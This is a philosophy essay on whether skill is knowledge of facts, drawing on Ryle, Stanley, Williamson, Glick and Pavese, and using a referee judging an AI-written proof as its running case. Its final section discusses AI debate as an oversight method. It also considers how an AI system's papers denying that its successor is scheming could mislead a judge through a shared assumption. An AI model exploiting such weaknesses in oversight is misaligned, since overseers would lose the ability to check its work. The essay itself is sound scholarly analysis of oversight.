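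Weatherson's better argument doesn't rely on a regress. When Oscar Wilde wished aloud that he had said something, James Whistler is supposed to have replied, "You will, Oscar, you will." Whistler can't have surveyed every possible reply, even unconsciously, because there are infinitely many. Part of his wit lay in which replies occurred to him at all. An intellectualist could say that Whistler knew which replies were relevant and that this knowledge guided him directly. Weatherson grants that this is coherent but thinks someone can know what is relevant and still lack the skill. In his example, Alice has spent a lot on video equipment that doesn't work. She knows perfectly well that the money already spent is no reason to keep the equipment, but she can't stop thinking about it, and she takes far longer than she should to buy a new system.

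The new referee is in a similar position if he knows that suspiciously easy steps deserve a second look but still overlooks them. Weatherson's conclusion is about skill, though, and he accepts that sentences with "knows how" frequently report knowledge of facts. So one could accept the linguistic argument about "The reviewer knows how to spot a flawed proof" and still hold that her skill is more than knowledge of the fact this sentence reports.

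### What Ryle was arguing against

Stanley says that if Ryle's opponents had to believe that people recite propositions to themselves before every intelligent act, Ryle refuted only a straw man. Ian Gallie made the same complaint to the Aristotelian Society in 1948. He said that the view Ryle refuted was too silly to be worth refuting, and that a more sensible version, which didn't apply to acts of thinking, escaped the regress.

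Kremer (2017) found people who held something close to the silly view in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*. The best example is Susan Stebbing, who founded the journal *Analysis* with Ryle. In *Logic in Practice* (1934), she imagines a man lying awake on a ship when someone shouts "Fire!" If he deals with the problem intelligently, she says, he grasps the situation, becomes explicitly aware of a question, and formulates the conditions an answer must meet. She also held that people who reason well have implicit knowledge of logical form, which is the "shuffle" Ryle complained about. But she admitted that seeing what is relevant takes "sagacity" as well as knowledge, and Kremer argues that she couldn't explain sagacity without giving up her view that intelligence is clear thinking.

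Another defence of Ryle is that he was asking a different question. According to *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action* (Bengson and Moffett, 2011), he began from the whole range of words like "clever", "prudent" and "silly", not from knowing how in particular. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, goes further and argues that Ryle's theory was mainly about action. Ryle wanted to know what makes an action intelligent, and he rejected the answer that its intelligence comes from a mental cause. On this reading, it would not help to replace knowledge of a fact with some other inner state that causes the behaviour, although Stanley thinks Ryle himself made that replacement.

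Small thinks that an intellectualist has to explain both why someone chooses a sensible way to act and how well she carries it out. In his example, a woman may know that she can open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door, pressing a button or ordering a subordinate to open it. Knowing these facts doesn't explain why she sensibly chose the knob. It also doesn't explain how well she turned it, since someone who doesn't know her own strength might choose the knob and rip it off.

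Stanley could say that she knows a much more specific fact, about exactly how to turn this knob with this much force. Then she must know a vast number of such facts, and we need to explain how she chooses among them. If the facts are more general, we need to explain how she applies them to the door in front of her. Stanley attributes both the choosing and the applying to automatic mechanisms. Small replies that the work of a mechanism inside her isn't *her* intelligence, just as the widening of her pupils in the dark isn't her action. This objection seems too quick, because much of what we admire in people, including Suzy's thinking of Jack, happens without their controlling it. But Small is right that choosing and applying these facts is a large part of skill, and that "she knows a way to do it" doesn't explain how she does either.

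### The pupil who cannot see that it follows

Ryle adapts another regress from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). It concerns reasoning itself, so it is the closest of his arguments to the reviewer's work. Imagine a pupil who accepts these two statements about the AI-written proof:

- (A) The bound holds only when n is greater than 10.
- (B) The lemma uses the bound when n is 7.

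He also understands the conclusion:

- (Z) The lemma uses the bound where it does not hold.

But he doesn't see that Z follows. His teacher therefore adds a premise:

- (C) If A and B are true, then Z is true.

The pupil accepts C, writes it down under the others, and still doesn't see that Z follows. The teacher adds that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The pupil accepts that too, and they can go on like this forever. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason," Ryle writes. On Ryle's view, to know a rule of inference is to know how to get from some facts to others, and the pupil lacks this know-how rather than another premise.

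Stanley replies that the pupil can't have understood C. On one theory of meaning, understanding "if" includes being disposed to accept Z once you accept A, B and C. The theory is controversial, and Stanley's co-author Williamson is one of its critics. An intellectualist could also say that the pupil knows the rule but doesn't think of it in a practical way, or can't see that it applies here. Weatherson, who sides with Ryle about skill, agrees with Stanley that the story doesn't show that knowledge of facts is passive. Knowing something may partly consist in being disposed to draw conclusions from it. The argument does refute the idea that reasoning well takes only enough premises, but an intellectualist can accept that if they think knowledge includes a readiness to infer.

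Ryle says that people show their knowledge of the rules of inference by avoiding, detecting and correcting fallacies as well as by making valid inferences. A pupil could know the name and definition of every fallacy in the textbook and still fail to recognise one on the page. If someone told him "this passage is an example of that fallacy", he could accept it on trust, as he accepted C, without seeing what was wrong. Many bad steps don't even have a name, and are bad simply because the conclusion doesn't follow. A skilled reader may balk at a step before she has any idea which rule it breaks, much as a fluent speaker stumbles over an ungrammatical sentence.

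However, the dull pupil can't make the step either, and in the pupil's case the inference is good. Failing to see that a conclusion follows is different from seeing that it doesn't, though the two may feel the same to the person. The reviewer differs from the pupil because she stops at the bad steps and goes smoothly through the good ones, however long or unfamiliar they are, which we can't find out from one proof.

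### Skill and habit

Ryle makes the same point about a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To decide whether it was luck or marksmanship, we look at his other shots, what he does when the wind picks up or the target moves, and the advice he gives his neighbour. A drunk chess player may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan, but it is luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he wouldn't applaud the same move from someone else.

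Skill, then, is a disposition, but Ryle doesn't think it is a simple one like the brittleness of glass. Brittle glass does more or less one thing when something hits it. Jane Austen needed a whole novel's worth of actions, words and feelings to show what sort of pride her heroine had, because no single reaction would have done it. Ryle thinks that skills are similarly many-sided. A boy who knows how to play chess makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats. He may have forgotten how to state the rules, or have picked them up by watching and never heard them stated at all. Nor does he do two things, consulting the rules and then moving. He does one thing in a particular way. (Ryle thinks that judging other people's performances can be an exercise of the same skill.)

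On this account, skill is an acquired disposition that works without any inner recital of rules, so it may look like mere habit. That is a problem for Ryle, because well-regulated clocks keep good time and circus seals perform their tricks flawlessly, and he doesn't want to call either intelligent. He answers that we build habits by drill and skills by training. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the motions until he can do them in his sleep, but nobody can read a map while asleep. Training includes plenty of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgement.

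The results differ too. Most of us walk along a pavement out of habit, without minding our steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests her footing, is ready for emergencies and doesn't repeat her mistakes. A habitual performance copies the one before, but in skilled work, Ryle writes, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". Drawing on later chapters of the book, Small adds that a skilled person heeds what she is doing and knows what it is without having to watch herself.

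Ryle's contrast between habit and skill is too neat in places. Small notes that Ryle treats sloping arms and smoking as the same sort of habit, although the first is an ability and the second a tendency, and even a smoker's habit shows itself in many ways, such as hunting through his pockets for matches. But the contrast is useful for the referee who distrusts papers that use a certain notation. If he learns that several of them were sound and the notation bothers him just as much next time, he has a habit, even if it has often led him to the right answer. He is acquiring a skill if he starts to notice which of those papers are actually careless. He can only do this if he finds out what became of the papers he judged, and without that feedback he may mistake his habit for a skill for years.

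### Later Rylean accounts

Because of cases like Susie's, few Ryleans now say that know-how is just an ability, and they differ about what to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wiggins holds that know-how comes from a bundle of practical abilities that make up the ethos of a practice. These abilities are closely connected to knowledge of facts but don't reduce to it. On this view, the reviewer's know-how belongs to the practice of mathematics, with its shared sense of what needs proof.

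Kieran Setiya, as quoted by Small, defines knowing how to do something as "being disposed to act on the relevant intention when one has it". Setiya adds that this doesn't guarantee success. The definition accounts well for Susie, whose intention leads her to smoke, though she doesn't intend the tapping that actually produces the result. It is less clear what the definition implies about the reviewer, because she can act on an intention to check the proof but not on an intention to be struck by a flaw.

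Löwenstein says that people know how to do an activity when they can do it well because they understand its standards. The body corrects faults in digestion, but nobody knows how to digest, because these corrections don't depend on anyone understanding what good digestion is. He also thinks that understanding an activity's standards requires knowing some facts about what it takes to meet them. To know how to referee, the reviewer must know, for example, that a proof with a gap in an essential step doesn't establish its theorem. Löwenstein therefore agrees with intellectualists that know-how requires knowledge of facts, and denies only that such knowledge is all there is to it.

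This is a sensible compromise, but it weakens his own regress argument. Against Stanley, Löwenstein argues that a person who acts intelligently on her knowledge of a fact must also apply it intelligently. In his own theory, though, he says that knowledge of standards can inform what she does simply as part of her background reasons, without any further exercise of know-how. He could reply that in his theory the ability makes the action intelligent, and the facts only help. But if some knowledge of facts can shape a skilled performance without anyone having to apply it, an intellectualist can ask why the knowledge that "this is a way for me to do it" can't do the same.

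## Whether a practical mode of presentation closes the gap between facts and skill

A woman who has never learnt to swim stands beside a pool with her instructor. He points at someone doing the crawl and tells her, "That is a way you could swim too." He is right, and she believes him because she has good reason to trust him. She now seems to know, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way she could swim, but she would still sink if she fell in.

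The example Pavese uses is awkward for intellectualists because the learner appears to know the fact that their truth condition requires. Glick calls this the sufficiency problem in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) and poses it as a challenge. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, there should be some proposition that no one can know without knowing how to swim. "One can swim by doing the backstroke" is not such a proposition, and adding detail doesn't help. A person can know that she could swim by kicking her legs like scissors and dragging her arms back through the water, and still not know how. Unlike Ryle's stupid chess player, who had learnt only general maxims, this learner knows something about herself.

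Stanley and Williamson address the difficulty in their 2001 article by saying that the learner knows the right fact but doesn't think of the way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation. Whether this answer works depends on what a practical mode of presentation is.

### The man in the mirror and the woman on the bicycle

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. In *Practical Representation*, Pavese compares someone who sees that there is a table in front of her with someone who has only been told so. They know the same fact but represent it differently.

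Such differences can change what people do, as they did for John, who saw his burning trousers in the mirror but didn't realise they were his. On one theory of propositions, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, a proposition about John contains John himself rather than an idea of him. So when John is the man in question, "that man's trousers are on fire" and his own "my trousers are on fire" express the same proposition. John believes it, but he is thinking of himself only as "that man". Something other than the proposition must explain why he doesn't reach for water, and philosophers call it the mode of presentation.

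Stanley and Williamson argue in the same way about Hannah, who is fit but can't ride a bicycle. She is watching someone ride in a way that she could ride too. The first of these sentences may then be true although the second is false:

- Hannah knows that that way is a way for her to ride a bicycle.
- Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle.

If the linguistic argument for intellectualism is sound, the second sentence requires only that Hannah know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. According to the first sentence, she does know this. So the second sentence must also convey how she thinks of that way, just as "he himself" conveys how John thinks of the man in the mirror.

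They add that thinking practically of a way to do something involves having "certain complex dispositions", just as thinking of a place as "here" does. Glick gives the example of Bob, who knows that Cambridge is cold but is about to leave his house there in a T-shirt because he has forgotten that he is back from the Riviera. He will fetch a coat when he realises that it is cold *here*.

### Does the argument assume what it should prove?

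Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, objects that the two cases are not parallel. Even without appealing to modes of presentation, we have reasons to think that John's two possible beliefs concern the same man and the same trousers. But the point in dispute between intellectualists and Ryleans is whether Hannah would be learning a fact of the first kind if she learnt how to ride. A Rylean will say that the first sentence can be true without the second because know-how isn't knowledge of a fact.

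Glick, who rejects practical modes of presentation for other reasons, thinks this charge of circularity fails. Stanley and Williamson have an independent reason for their premise, the linguistic argument, and Noë doesn't say which step of it is wrong. Rusu defends Noë in *Practical Modes of Presentation*. Even if Hannah would be learning a fact, he says, Stanley and Williamson haven't shown that the missing mode of presentation has to be practical, or what it would consist of.

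Rusu is right about this. The example shows that Hannah lacks something, and "practical mode of presentation" is so far only a name for what she lacks. Someone who already accepts intellectualism on linguistic grounds has a reason to look for one, but the example gives nobody else a reason to become an intellectualist.

### Does it bring know-how back in?

John Koethe argued in 2002 that the name conceals the very thing the theory is supposed to explain. His argument, as Glick reports it, starts from something Stanley and Williamson seem to accept: a person who knows how to do a thing, and faces no obstacle, is able to do it. Now suppose that the learner thought of the crawl under a practical mode of presentation but didn't know how to carry it out. She might then be unable to swim although nothing was stopping her. To rule this out, the practical mode must include knowing how to carry out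 the crawl, and the theory becomes:

> S knows how to swim if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for her to swim and knows how to carry out w.

This explains knowing how to swim by knowing how to do something else.

An intellectualist could accept the circle. Every assassination is a killing, even though we may be unable to say which killings are assassinations without using the word "assassination" or something close to it. Know-how might be a kind of knowledge of facts in the same way. But Glick points out that the formula doesn't imply that it is. People who regret something believe that it happened, but it doesn't follow that regret is a kind of belief. Similarly, know-how might always come with knowledge of a fact without being such knowledge.

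The other response is to deny that a person who knows how to do something and faces no obstacle must be able to do it. The core of Stanley and Williamson's theory does not require that principle. But rejecting it makes it harder to say what a practical mode of presentation adds, since the learner could have one and still sink.

### Which comes first?

Stanley later tried to show that everyone has reason to believe in practical ways of thinking. He mentions Heidegger's remarks on tools and borrows Christopher Peacocke's idea of an "action-based" way of thinking. In Glick's version of Peacocke's case, a pianist plays an intricate passage and thinks of her finger movements as *these* movements. Later she reads an exact description of which fingers pressed which keys, and it surprises her. She evidently has two ways of thinking of the same movements.

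Glick accepts that she did, but asks what was practical about the first. It can't be the feeling of her limbs moving, because people know how to do calculations without moving, and some people have learnt to move without any sense of where their limbs are. It also can't be a memory of what the action is like, because Joe, who last wiggled his ears many years ago, may still know how to do it even if he has forgotten how it feels.

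Glick's more important objection is that the intellectualist may have the order of explanation backwards. The pianist can think of her movements as *these* because she can make them, and she can make them because she knows how. If so, the special thought is a result of her know-how. The intellectualist needs it to be part of the know-how itself, and neither the hammer example nor the piano example shows that it is. Similarly, the reviewer might be able to think "this is how I catch a bad proof" only because twenty years of reading have taught her how to catch them.

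Rusu sketches a reply. A student of archery already knows in a practical way how to hold things, stretch her arms and coordinate her movements, and she can use this knowledge to learn to shoot, so some practical knowledge does come before the new skill. But we can also ask whether she knew facts about stretching her arm before she could stretch it, or had those thoughts only later. The reply needs to explain where this series of skills begins. Glick's examples don't settle the order either, since they fit either order, but he does show that the intellectualist has assumed one without arguing for it.

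### "If only she thought of it differently"

Glick also doubts that know-how resembles thoughts about "I" and "here". In John Perry's example, a shopper leaves a trail of sugar through a supermarket without realising that the torn bag is in his own cart. He would know what was wrong if only he thought of the person making the mess as himself. It sounds much less natural to say that Hannah would know how to ride if only she thought of that way of riding differently.

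Perhaps Hannah can't think of it in the right way because she lacks the concept. Glick replies that we can easily understand how someone who is in Cambridge but has never heard of it lacks the concept she needs to know that *Cambridge* is cold, but that we don't naturally describe Hannah's trouble this way. Rusu thinks Glick goes too far, because a cyclist probably does think about riding differently from someone who has only watched it. But he thinks this difference doesn't explain why the cyclist stays upright.

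That leaves the dispositions. Glick compares two people in their eighties: a former ski jumper, now in a wheelchair, who remembers everything she ever knew about triple back flips, and a man who has read all about them but has never skied. Early intellectualists should say that she still knows how to do a triple back flip, since they deny that a person loses know-how by losing the ability. Then she must now have some disposition that he lacks. She no longer has the most obvious one, a disposition to do the flip when she wants to. She may differ from him in other ways, for example by flinching when a young jumper takes off too late, but neither Stanley nor Williamson has said which dispositions make the difference.

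### Doing without the notion

Stanley has a second answer, which relies on the meaning of "could" changing with context and doesn't need practical modes of presentation. When the instructor tells the learner "You could swim that way", he means after some lessons. When we ask whether she knows how to swim, we are asking about ways she could swim with her body as it is today. She knows only the first of these two facts.

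Glick objects that the same difference appears when the wording is identical. Hannah may know that *that is how to ride a bicycle* and not know *how to ride a bicycle*. Both sentences contain "how to ride a bicycle", so Stanley needs to explain why we should read it as "after training" in the first and "today" in the second.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself in the pool the day before and tells her, truly, that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She believes it, but she would drown if someone threw her in. She seems to know the restricted fact and still lack the know-how.

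Stanley could reply that we should hold Mary's mind fixed as well as her body. In situations where she has forgotten as much as she has now, she sinks, so it isn't true that she could swim in the way on the recording. This deals with the case, but what Mary has forgotten is how to swim, so the reply explains her lack of know-how by what she could do without that know-how.

The case also matters for intellectualists who accept that know-how requires ability. As Glick notes, they can say that a person knows how to swim if she knows that she is *able* to swim in some way. The learner at the pool is not a counterexample to this view, because she isn't able to swim. But if Mary is still able to swim, and knows it from the recording, she is a counterexample to it too. These intellectualists could answer that someone who would drown isn't able to swim, whatever her muscles could do, which seems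 at least as natural as the encyclopedia's description of her.

### Practical thinking as a program

Pavese gives the most detailed account of practical modes of presentation. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, acknowledges that many philosophers find them mysterious, and proposes that we already have examples in computer science. The idea comes from Pavese's 2015 article *Practical Senses*, which borrows Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, a way of determining what an expression refers to. A program likewise determines a result, and several programs may determine the same one.

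*A Theory of Practical Meaning* (Pavese 2017) explains a method as a way of breaking a task into parts. For example, two sets of directions from Piazza Vittorio Veneto to the Mole Antonelliana in Turin lead to the same building but divide the walk into different turns. For the task to be completed, the division has to stop at *elementary operations*, which a person or machine can perform without performing any smaller operation as a part.

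Pavese's main example is multiplication. In words, the program is roughly this:

> To multiply n by m, answer 0 if m is 0. Otherwise, multiply n by m − 1 and add n to the result.

To find 3 × 2, a machine first needs 3 × 1, and for that it needs 3 × 0, which is 0. It adds 3 to get 3 × 1, then adds 3 again to get 6. It can do this if it can already add, store a number and carry out steps in order. Another machine might do a whole run of additions as a single operation, so the instruction "multiply" would break into different steps for that machine. The *practical meaning* of an instruction therefore depends on what the machine can already do.

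A machine also needs ways to combine its operations, such as doing one after another, repeating one, or doing one only if some condition holds. In people, the set of elementary operations changes with practice. In one such change, which psychologists call *chunking*, a sequence of separate movements becomes a single unit that the person performs directly.

On this account, to think of the crawl practically is to represent it as an arrangement of things one can already do and combine. The learner at the pool sees the crawl but can't break it down this way. This answers Koethe, because it explains knowing how to do the whole task by the abilities to do its parts, without mentioning know-how for the whole. It also partly answers Glick. The elementary abilities come first, but the ability to do the whole task comes from grasping how the parts fit together. Someone who can already crack, whisk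 and fry eggs may learn to make an omelette by reading a recipe.

Swimming isn't much like that. A learner may be able to kick, pull with her arms and turn her head to breathe, understand how these movements go together, and still sink when she tries to do them all at once. Pavese could say that she can't yet *combine* them. But then weeks of practice mostly give her new elementary abilities and new ways of combining them, and she must have these before she can think of the crawl practically. For skills that people learn by practice, Glick's question about the order of explanation remains open.

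Pavese considers another objection, that programmers understand programs they couldn't carry out themselves. One reply is that they understand the program but not *practically*, much as Ale can know that Giorgio is Italian but can't know it by thinking "I am Italian". The other is that the abilities needed to run a program help determine which function it computes, so a programmer without those abilities may understand only a different function. On both replies, a thought counts as practical only if the thinker has the abilities it calls for. This guarantees that anyone with the practical thought has the ability, but it also raises the question of how much the thought explains.

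### Checking a short proof

The program model fits some kinds of proof-checking very well. Take this short argument about a whole number n:

1. n is even. (given)
2. If n is even, then n² is even. (given)
3. n² is even. (from 1 and 2)
4. If n is a multiple of 4, then n² is even. (given)
5. n is a multiple of 4. (from 3 and 4)

Suppose that the only rule of inference allowed is modus ponens, which takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". A checker could follow this program:

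> Start at the first line. If a line is marked "given", move on. If it isn't, look at the two lines it cites. If one of them is "if A, then B", the other is A, and the current line is B, move on. Otherwise, report the line and stop. If no lines are left, report that every step follows.

The checker skips lines 1 and 2. Line 3 cites them and fits the pattern, with "n is even" as A and "n² is even" as B. Line 4 is given. Line 5 cites lines 3 and 4. Line 4 has the form "if A, then B", with "n is a multiple of 4" as A, so the other cited line should be "n is a multiple of 4". It is "n² is even", so the checker reports line 5. The report is correct because 2 and its square are both even, but 2 isn't a multiple of 4.

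The elementary operations here are finding a line, telling whether two sentences are the same, moving on and reporting. A child learning to read might have to compare the sentences word by word, while most adults do it at a glance. A logician may take in all of line 5 at once and see that the inference runs backwards. The three would follow different programs for the same task, as Pavese's account allows. Mosdell, a critic of the account, agrees in *Modeling Practical Thinking* that it suits tasks like modus ponens and multiplication.

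Unlike the checker, which always reports a line, the reviewer couldn't name one. This difference isn't a serious problem for Pavese, because a program could also detect a flaw without locating it. It could add a little to a running total whenever something looked odd and report "flawed" when the total got high enough, without recording where the oddities were.

### When the skill is one of noticing

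It is harder to say what "looked odd" involves. Suppose the reviewer follows an instruction like "if a hard step looks too easy, be suspicious". Most of her skill is in telling *when* a hard step looks too easy. A multiplication program also includes a test, whether m is 0, but that test takes hardly any skill. The new referee who memorised the reviewer's advice follows her instruction less well than she does only because he can't tell when it applies.

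She also can't notice a flaw at will. A swimmer can decide to kick, but the reviewer can only decide to look carefully, and she may or may not notice a flaw when she does. If noticing appears anywhere in her program, it appears as a condition she can detect.

Noticing a suspicious step may be elementary for her. Perhaps she used to compare each step with examples, and long practice has turned the comparison into a single act. Pavese allows for this case, and says that the practical meaning of an elementary task is a way of breaking it into *no* parts. But then the program doesn't explain how she notices. Mosdell makes this complaint about basic actions in general, such as raising an arm or wiggling an ear. The account explains complex abilities by simpler ones and leaves the simplest unexplained. That may matter little for multiplication, where the simplest operations are adding and storing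 numbers, but the unexplained part may be almost all of the reviewer's skill.

The other possibility is that the noticing does have parts, but they are brain operations that she doesn't perform herself. Her visual system and memory might compare the page with thousands of others in a fraction of a second. Mosdell thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because we would still need to know how something *she* does arises from operations she neither performs nor controls. Another worry is that she might know that "this way of reading" works without knowing anything about the comparisons, even though the comparisons make her a better reader than the new referee.

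Mosdell has two further objections. The first is that programs are precise and many human judgements aren't. A weekend mechanic tightens a bolt until it is snug, and can't tell 14 newton metres of torque from 15. "Too easy for a step this hard" is presumably a rough judgement of the same sort. But the program model can allow rough tests, since "stop when the bolt feels snug" is a good instruction. Grasping the instruction would then no longer guarantee success, and that guarantee was supposed to be an advantage of the model.

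He also argues that programs need a description of the sort of result they are searching for, while people can start with an aim as vague as having something unusual for breakfast. This is more of a problem for inventing a proof than for checking one. The reviewer can't predict what sort of error she will find, but she knows that the argument either establishes its conclusion or doesn't.

### A practical way of knowing an ordinary fact

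Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, doubt that Fregean senses could explain behaviour, because senses are abstract, like numbers, and abstract things don't cause anything. Pavese could reply that a person's *representing* a method is a state of the brain, which can cause behaviour. Similarly, Schwartz and Drayson suggest that two representations of the same thing may differ in their physical form or their role in the mind, and that we could call this a difference in mode of presentation without bringing in abstract senses.

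According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Waights Hickman (2019) and Cath (2020) think that intellectualists can do without a practical mode of presentation, a special practical way of thinking of a fact. They propose instead that the way of *knowing* the fact is practical, or "executive". The learner and the swimmer could then know the same fact about the crawl and think of it in the same way, but only the swimmer would know it practically.

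One advantage of this is that nobody has to say Hannah would stay upright if she thought about cycling differently. It also fits the new referee rather well. He and the reviewer both know that a bound proves nothing outside its range, and they would explain it in the same words, but that knowledge makes only the reviewer uneasy on reading the bad lemma.

An intellectualist who takes this view has to say what knowing a fact in the executive way involves. If it is just being able to act well on the fact, a Rylean will answer that this ability is the know-how, and that the fact is one of the things a person uses in exercising it. The intellectualist can repeat the reply to Ryle's regress, that knowing a fact includes being ready to act on it. That is plausible for a driver who knows that the light is red, but less plausible for the bound, because the referee would have the same knowledge of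 the bound by most ordinary standards and would still miss the error.

### What each side still has to show

Glick uses a comparison to show what a defender of practical modes of presentation must explain. Suppose someone claimed that knowing George Bush is just knowing *that* George Bush exists, under an "acquaintance-based mode of presentation" available only to people who have met or spoken to him. Nobody would be convinced. The new term labels the difference between people who know Bush and people who have only heard of him, but only the meeting explains that difference. Pavese's account does better for tasks with interesting parts, because it explains how someone who can add comes to be able to multiply. Nobody has yet given a similar account of noticing. An intellectualist needs to say what the reviewer represents, beyond the fact that she can do it, when she represents *this* way of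 catching bad proofs.

But the critics haven't shown that a person could have the know-how without knowing the fact. Pavese describes Miriam, who has been blind from birth, is brilliant with numbers, and has never heard of chess. She learns algebraic rules that happen to translate the rules of chess. Later she gains her sight and sees a chessboard, and she can match her rules to the pieces in two ways. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen swap roles. She can follow either set of rules perfectly, but she doesn't know how to play chess until she learns which one is chess.

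A graduate student who reads proofs could be in a similar position. Suppose he gets restless whenever an argument is unsound, and rarely otherwise, but puts it down to tiredness. His reactions are as good as the reviewer's, but it would be odd to say that he knows how to spot a flawed proof. He would start to know how when he realised that his restlessness indicated a flaw, which is a fact about a way he could spot one. A Rylean can say that this fact only lets him use a skill he already had, but then has to explain why we don't credit him with the know-how before he learns it.

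## What a critic must be able to do in order to judge

When they referee, the reviewer and the graduate student react to proofs that someone else has written, whereas most of the stock examples in this debate are performers, such as swimmers, cyclists and pianists. Ryle did discuss people who judge, and he thought they draw on the same know-how as the people they are judging.

Ryle describes a boy who plays chess and protests at illegal moves but may be unable to state the rules. If the boy has to teach a beginner, Ryle says, he may be able to do it only by making correct moves himself and cancelling the beginner's wrong ones. For Ryle, the boy exercises his knowledge of how to play when he rejects a wrong move, even if he gives no reason.

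Later in the chapter Ryle compares two spectators at a chess match, only one of whom can play. Both see every move equally clearly, but only the one who plays can see that a move was stupid. Ryle's explanation is that this spectator can follow the game because he knows how to play it. Ryle rejects the view that the spectator infers what is happening in the players' minds, as one might infer from a railway signal that somebody in the signal box has pulled a lever. He objects that, on the theory behind this view, nobody can look inside another person's mind to check such inferences. (*What you know when you know how someone behaves* notes that his targets here closely resemble two later theories, on which we understand other people by applying a theory of the mind or by simulating their thinking in our own minds.)

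A competent critic of prose, embroidery or experimental technique must have "some mastery" of writing, sewing or experimenting. Somebody who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses the same knowledge to tie the knot, to correct a pupil's attempt, and to work out what mistake made a knot slip. A commentator on Plato needn't be an original philosopher, but if he can appreciate the force of Plato's arguments, he knows how to do part of what Plato knew how to do.

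### Two provisos and a hunch

The first of Ryle's two provisos is that judging a performance doesn't require the ability to formulate criticisms or lessons. A well-trained sailor boy can tie complex knots and tell whether someone else is tying them correctly, but he probably can't describe how to tie them. Ryle helps explain why in his 1945 address, where he says that giving advice about how to behave takes at least three techniques beyond knowing how to behave, the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. A person could lack all three and still judge well.

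The sailor boy, though, could presumably point to the strand that goes the wrong way, or take the rope and tie the knot properly. He has a diagnosis and lacks only the words for it, while the reviewer couldn't point to the bad lemma.

The second proviso is that judging takes less competence than performing. A person can recognise genius without having it, and a good drama critic may be an indifferent actor. If people could understand only what they could fully do themselves, there would be no pupils, because pupils have to follow things they can't yet do. But it's unclear from Ryle's own examples how much "some mastery" requires. He mentions literary critics who laid down admirable rules of style in dreadful prose, and a boxer who dithers in the ring but might be a brilliant critic of boxing. If these people have enough of the skill to count, the requirement excludes few people.

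Ryle's remark about the hunch, which comes from a passage on conscience, is closer to the reviewer's situation. A man who usually behaves well is puzzled about what to do, so he recites maxims to himself and tries to argue his way to a decision, as an adolescent still learning how to behave might. Ryle says the man could be bad at this without being a bad man, and that while arguing this way he may have a correct hunch about his own arguments.

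The man may have such a hunch because he balks at a bad step, as a good reasoner does. Or perhaps the argument concludes that he should break a promise, he senses from knowing how to behave that he shouldn't, and he infers that the argument must have gone wrong somewhere. The second explanation fits the passage rather well, since the man's skill is in behaving. But then his know-how lets him sense only that the *conclusion* is wrong, and judging the conclusion is a poor guide to whether the argument is valid, since invalid arguments often have true conclusions.

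The reviewer may be convinced that the proof is flawed because the theorem seems too good to be true, or because the argument seems too weak to prove it. Only the second reason concerns the proof as written. A referee who could sense only false theorems would have had little to react to in the eleven OpenAI preprints.

### How much mastery is "some"?

The man with the hunch is judging his own reasoning, but an overseer may have to judge reasoning that she could never have produced. Ryle's nearest example is the ordinary chess player who watches a champion. He can partly follow the champion's strategy, and after much study he may completely understand how the champion won a particular match, but he can never fully anticipate how the champion will play the next one. Ryle adds that know-how comes in degrees, while knowledge of a single fact doesn't. A boy can know only some of the counties of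 England, but he can't partly know that Sussex is one.

A deductive argument establishes its conclusion if its premises are true and every step follows, so a reader who can judge each step of a proof can in principle judge the whole, even if she could never have invented it. This is harder in practice because even rare mistakes add up. If she wrongly objects to one good step in a thousand, and her mistakes are independent, she will raise at least one false alarm in about 63 percent of sound proofs that are a thousand steps long. Written proofs also leave steps out, and filling them in takes some of the skill that writing them took.

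Rejecting a proof takes less mastery than accepting it. One bad step is enough to break a proof, so a specialist who understands only the seventh section may be able to reject the whole paper, although she couldn't accept it. This helps overseers, since partial mastery of a subject can be enough to judge that something is wrong.

Some AI safety researchers hope to exploit this through *debate*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that in a debate, powerful AI systems reduce a hard question to disagreements that a limited judge can settle. One system might attack the AI-written proof while another defends it. The attacker says that the seventh section fails, then that its main lemma fails, then that the lemma misuses a bound. In the end they disagree only about whether a bound that holds when n is greater than 10 covers the case where n is 7, which a schoolchild could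 settle. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how a weak judge can use debate to assess computations it could not carry out itself. But the judge relies on the attacker to find the flaw, which a child alone with the paper would not find. Even with two debaters, the judge may be swayed by how they frame true evidence.

Being able to judge each part of an argument helps less when the whole isn't a chain of deductions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose that each paper has a one in five chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on a single assumption that has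 a one in five chance of being false, and they all mislead when it is, the chance is at least one in five. A judge who assessed every paper correctly but missed the shared assumption could still be wildly overconfident about the whole.

Dividing up the work also fails if the judges can't do the parts. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the job into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Ryle could say that many of the small tasks would still require an understanding of string theory, of which the workers have no mastery at all.

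### What an intellectualist would ask of the critic

On the intellectualist's truth condition, a critic knows how to tell good proofs from bad if and only if she knows, of some way of telling them apart, that it is a way for her to do so. Knowing how to write proofs would be knowing a different fact, about a way of writing them. An intellectualist can therefore easily allow for a critic who produces nothing, such as Stanley and Williamson's wine-taster, who need never have made any wine.

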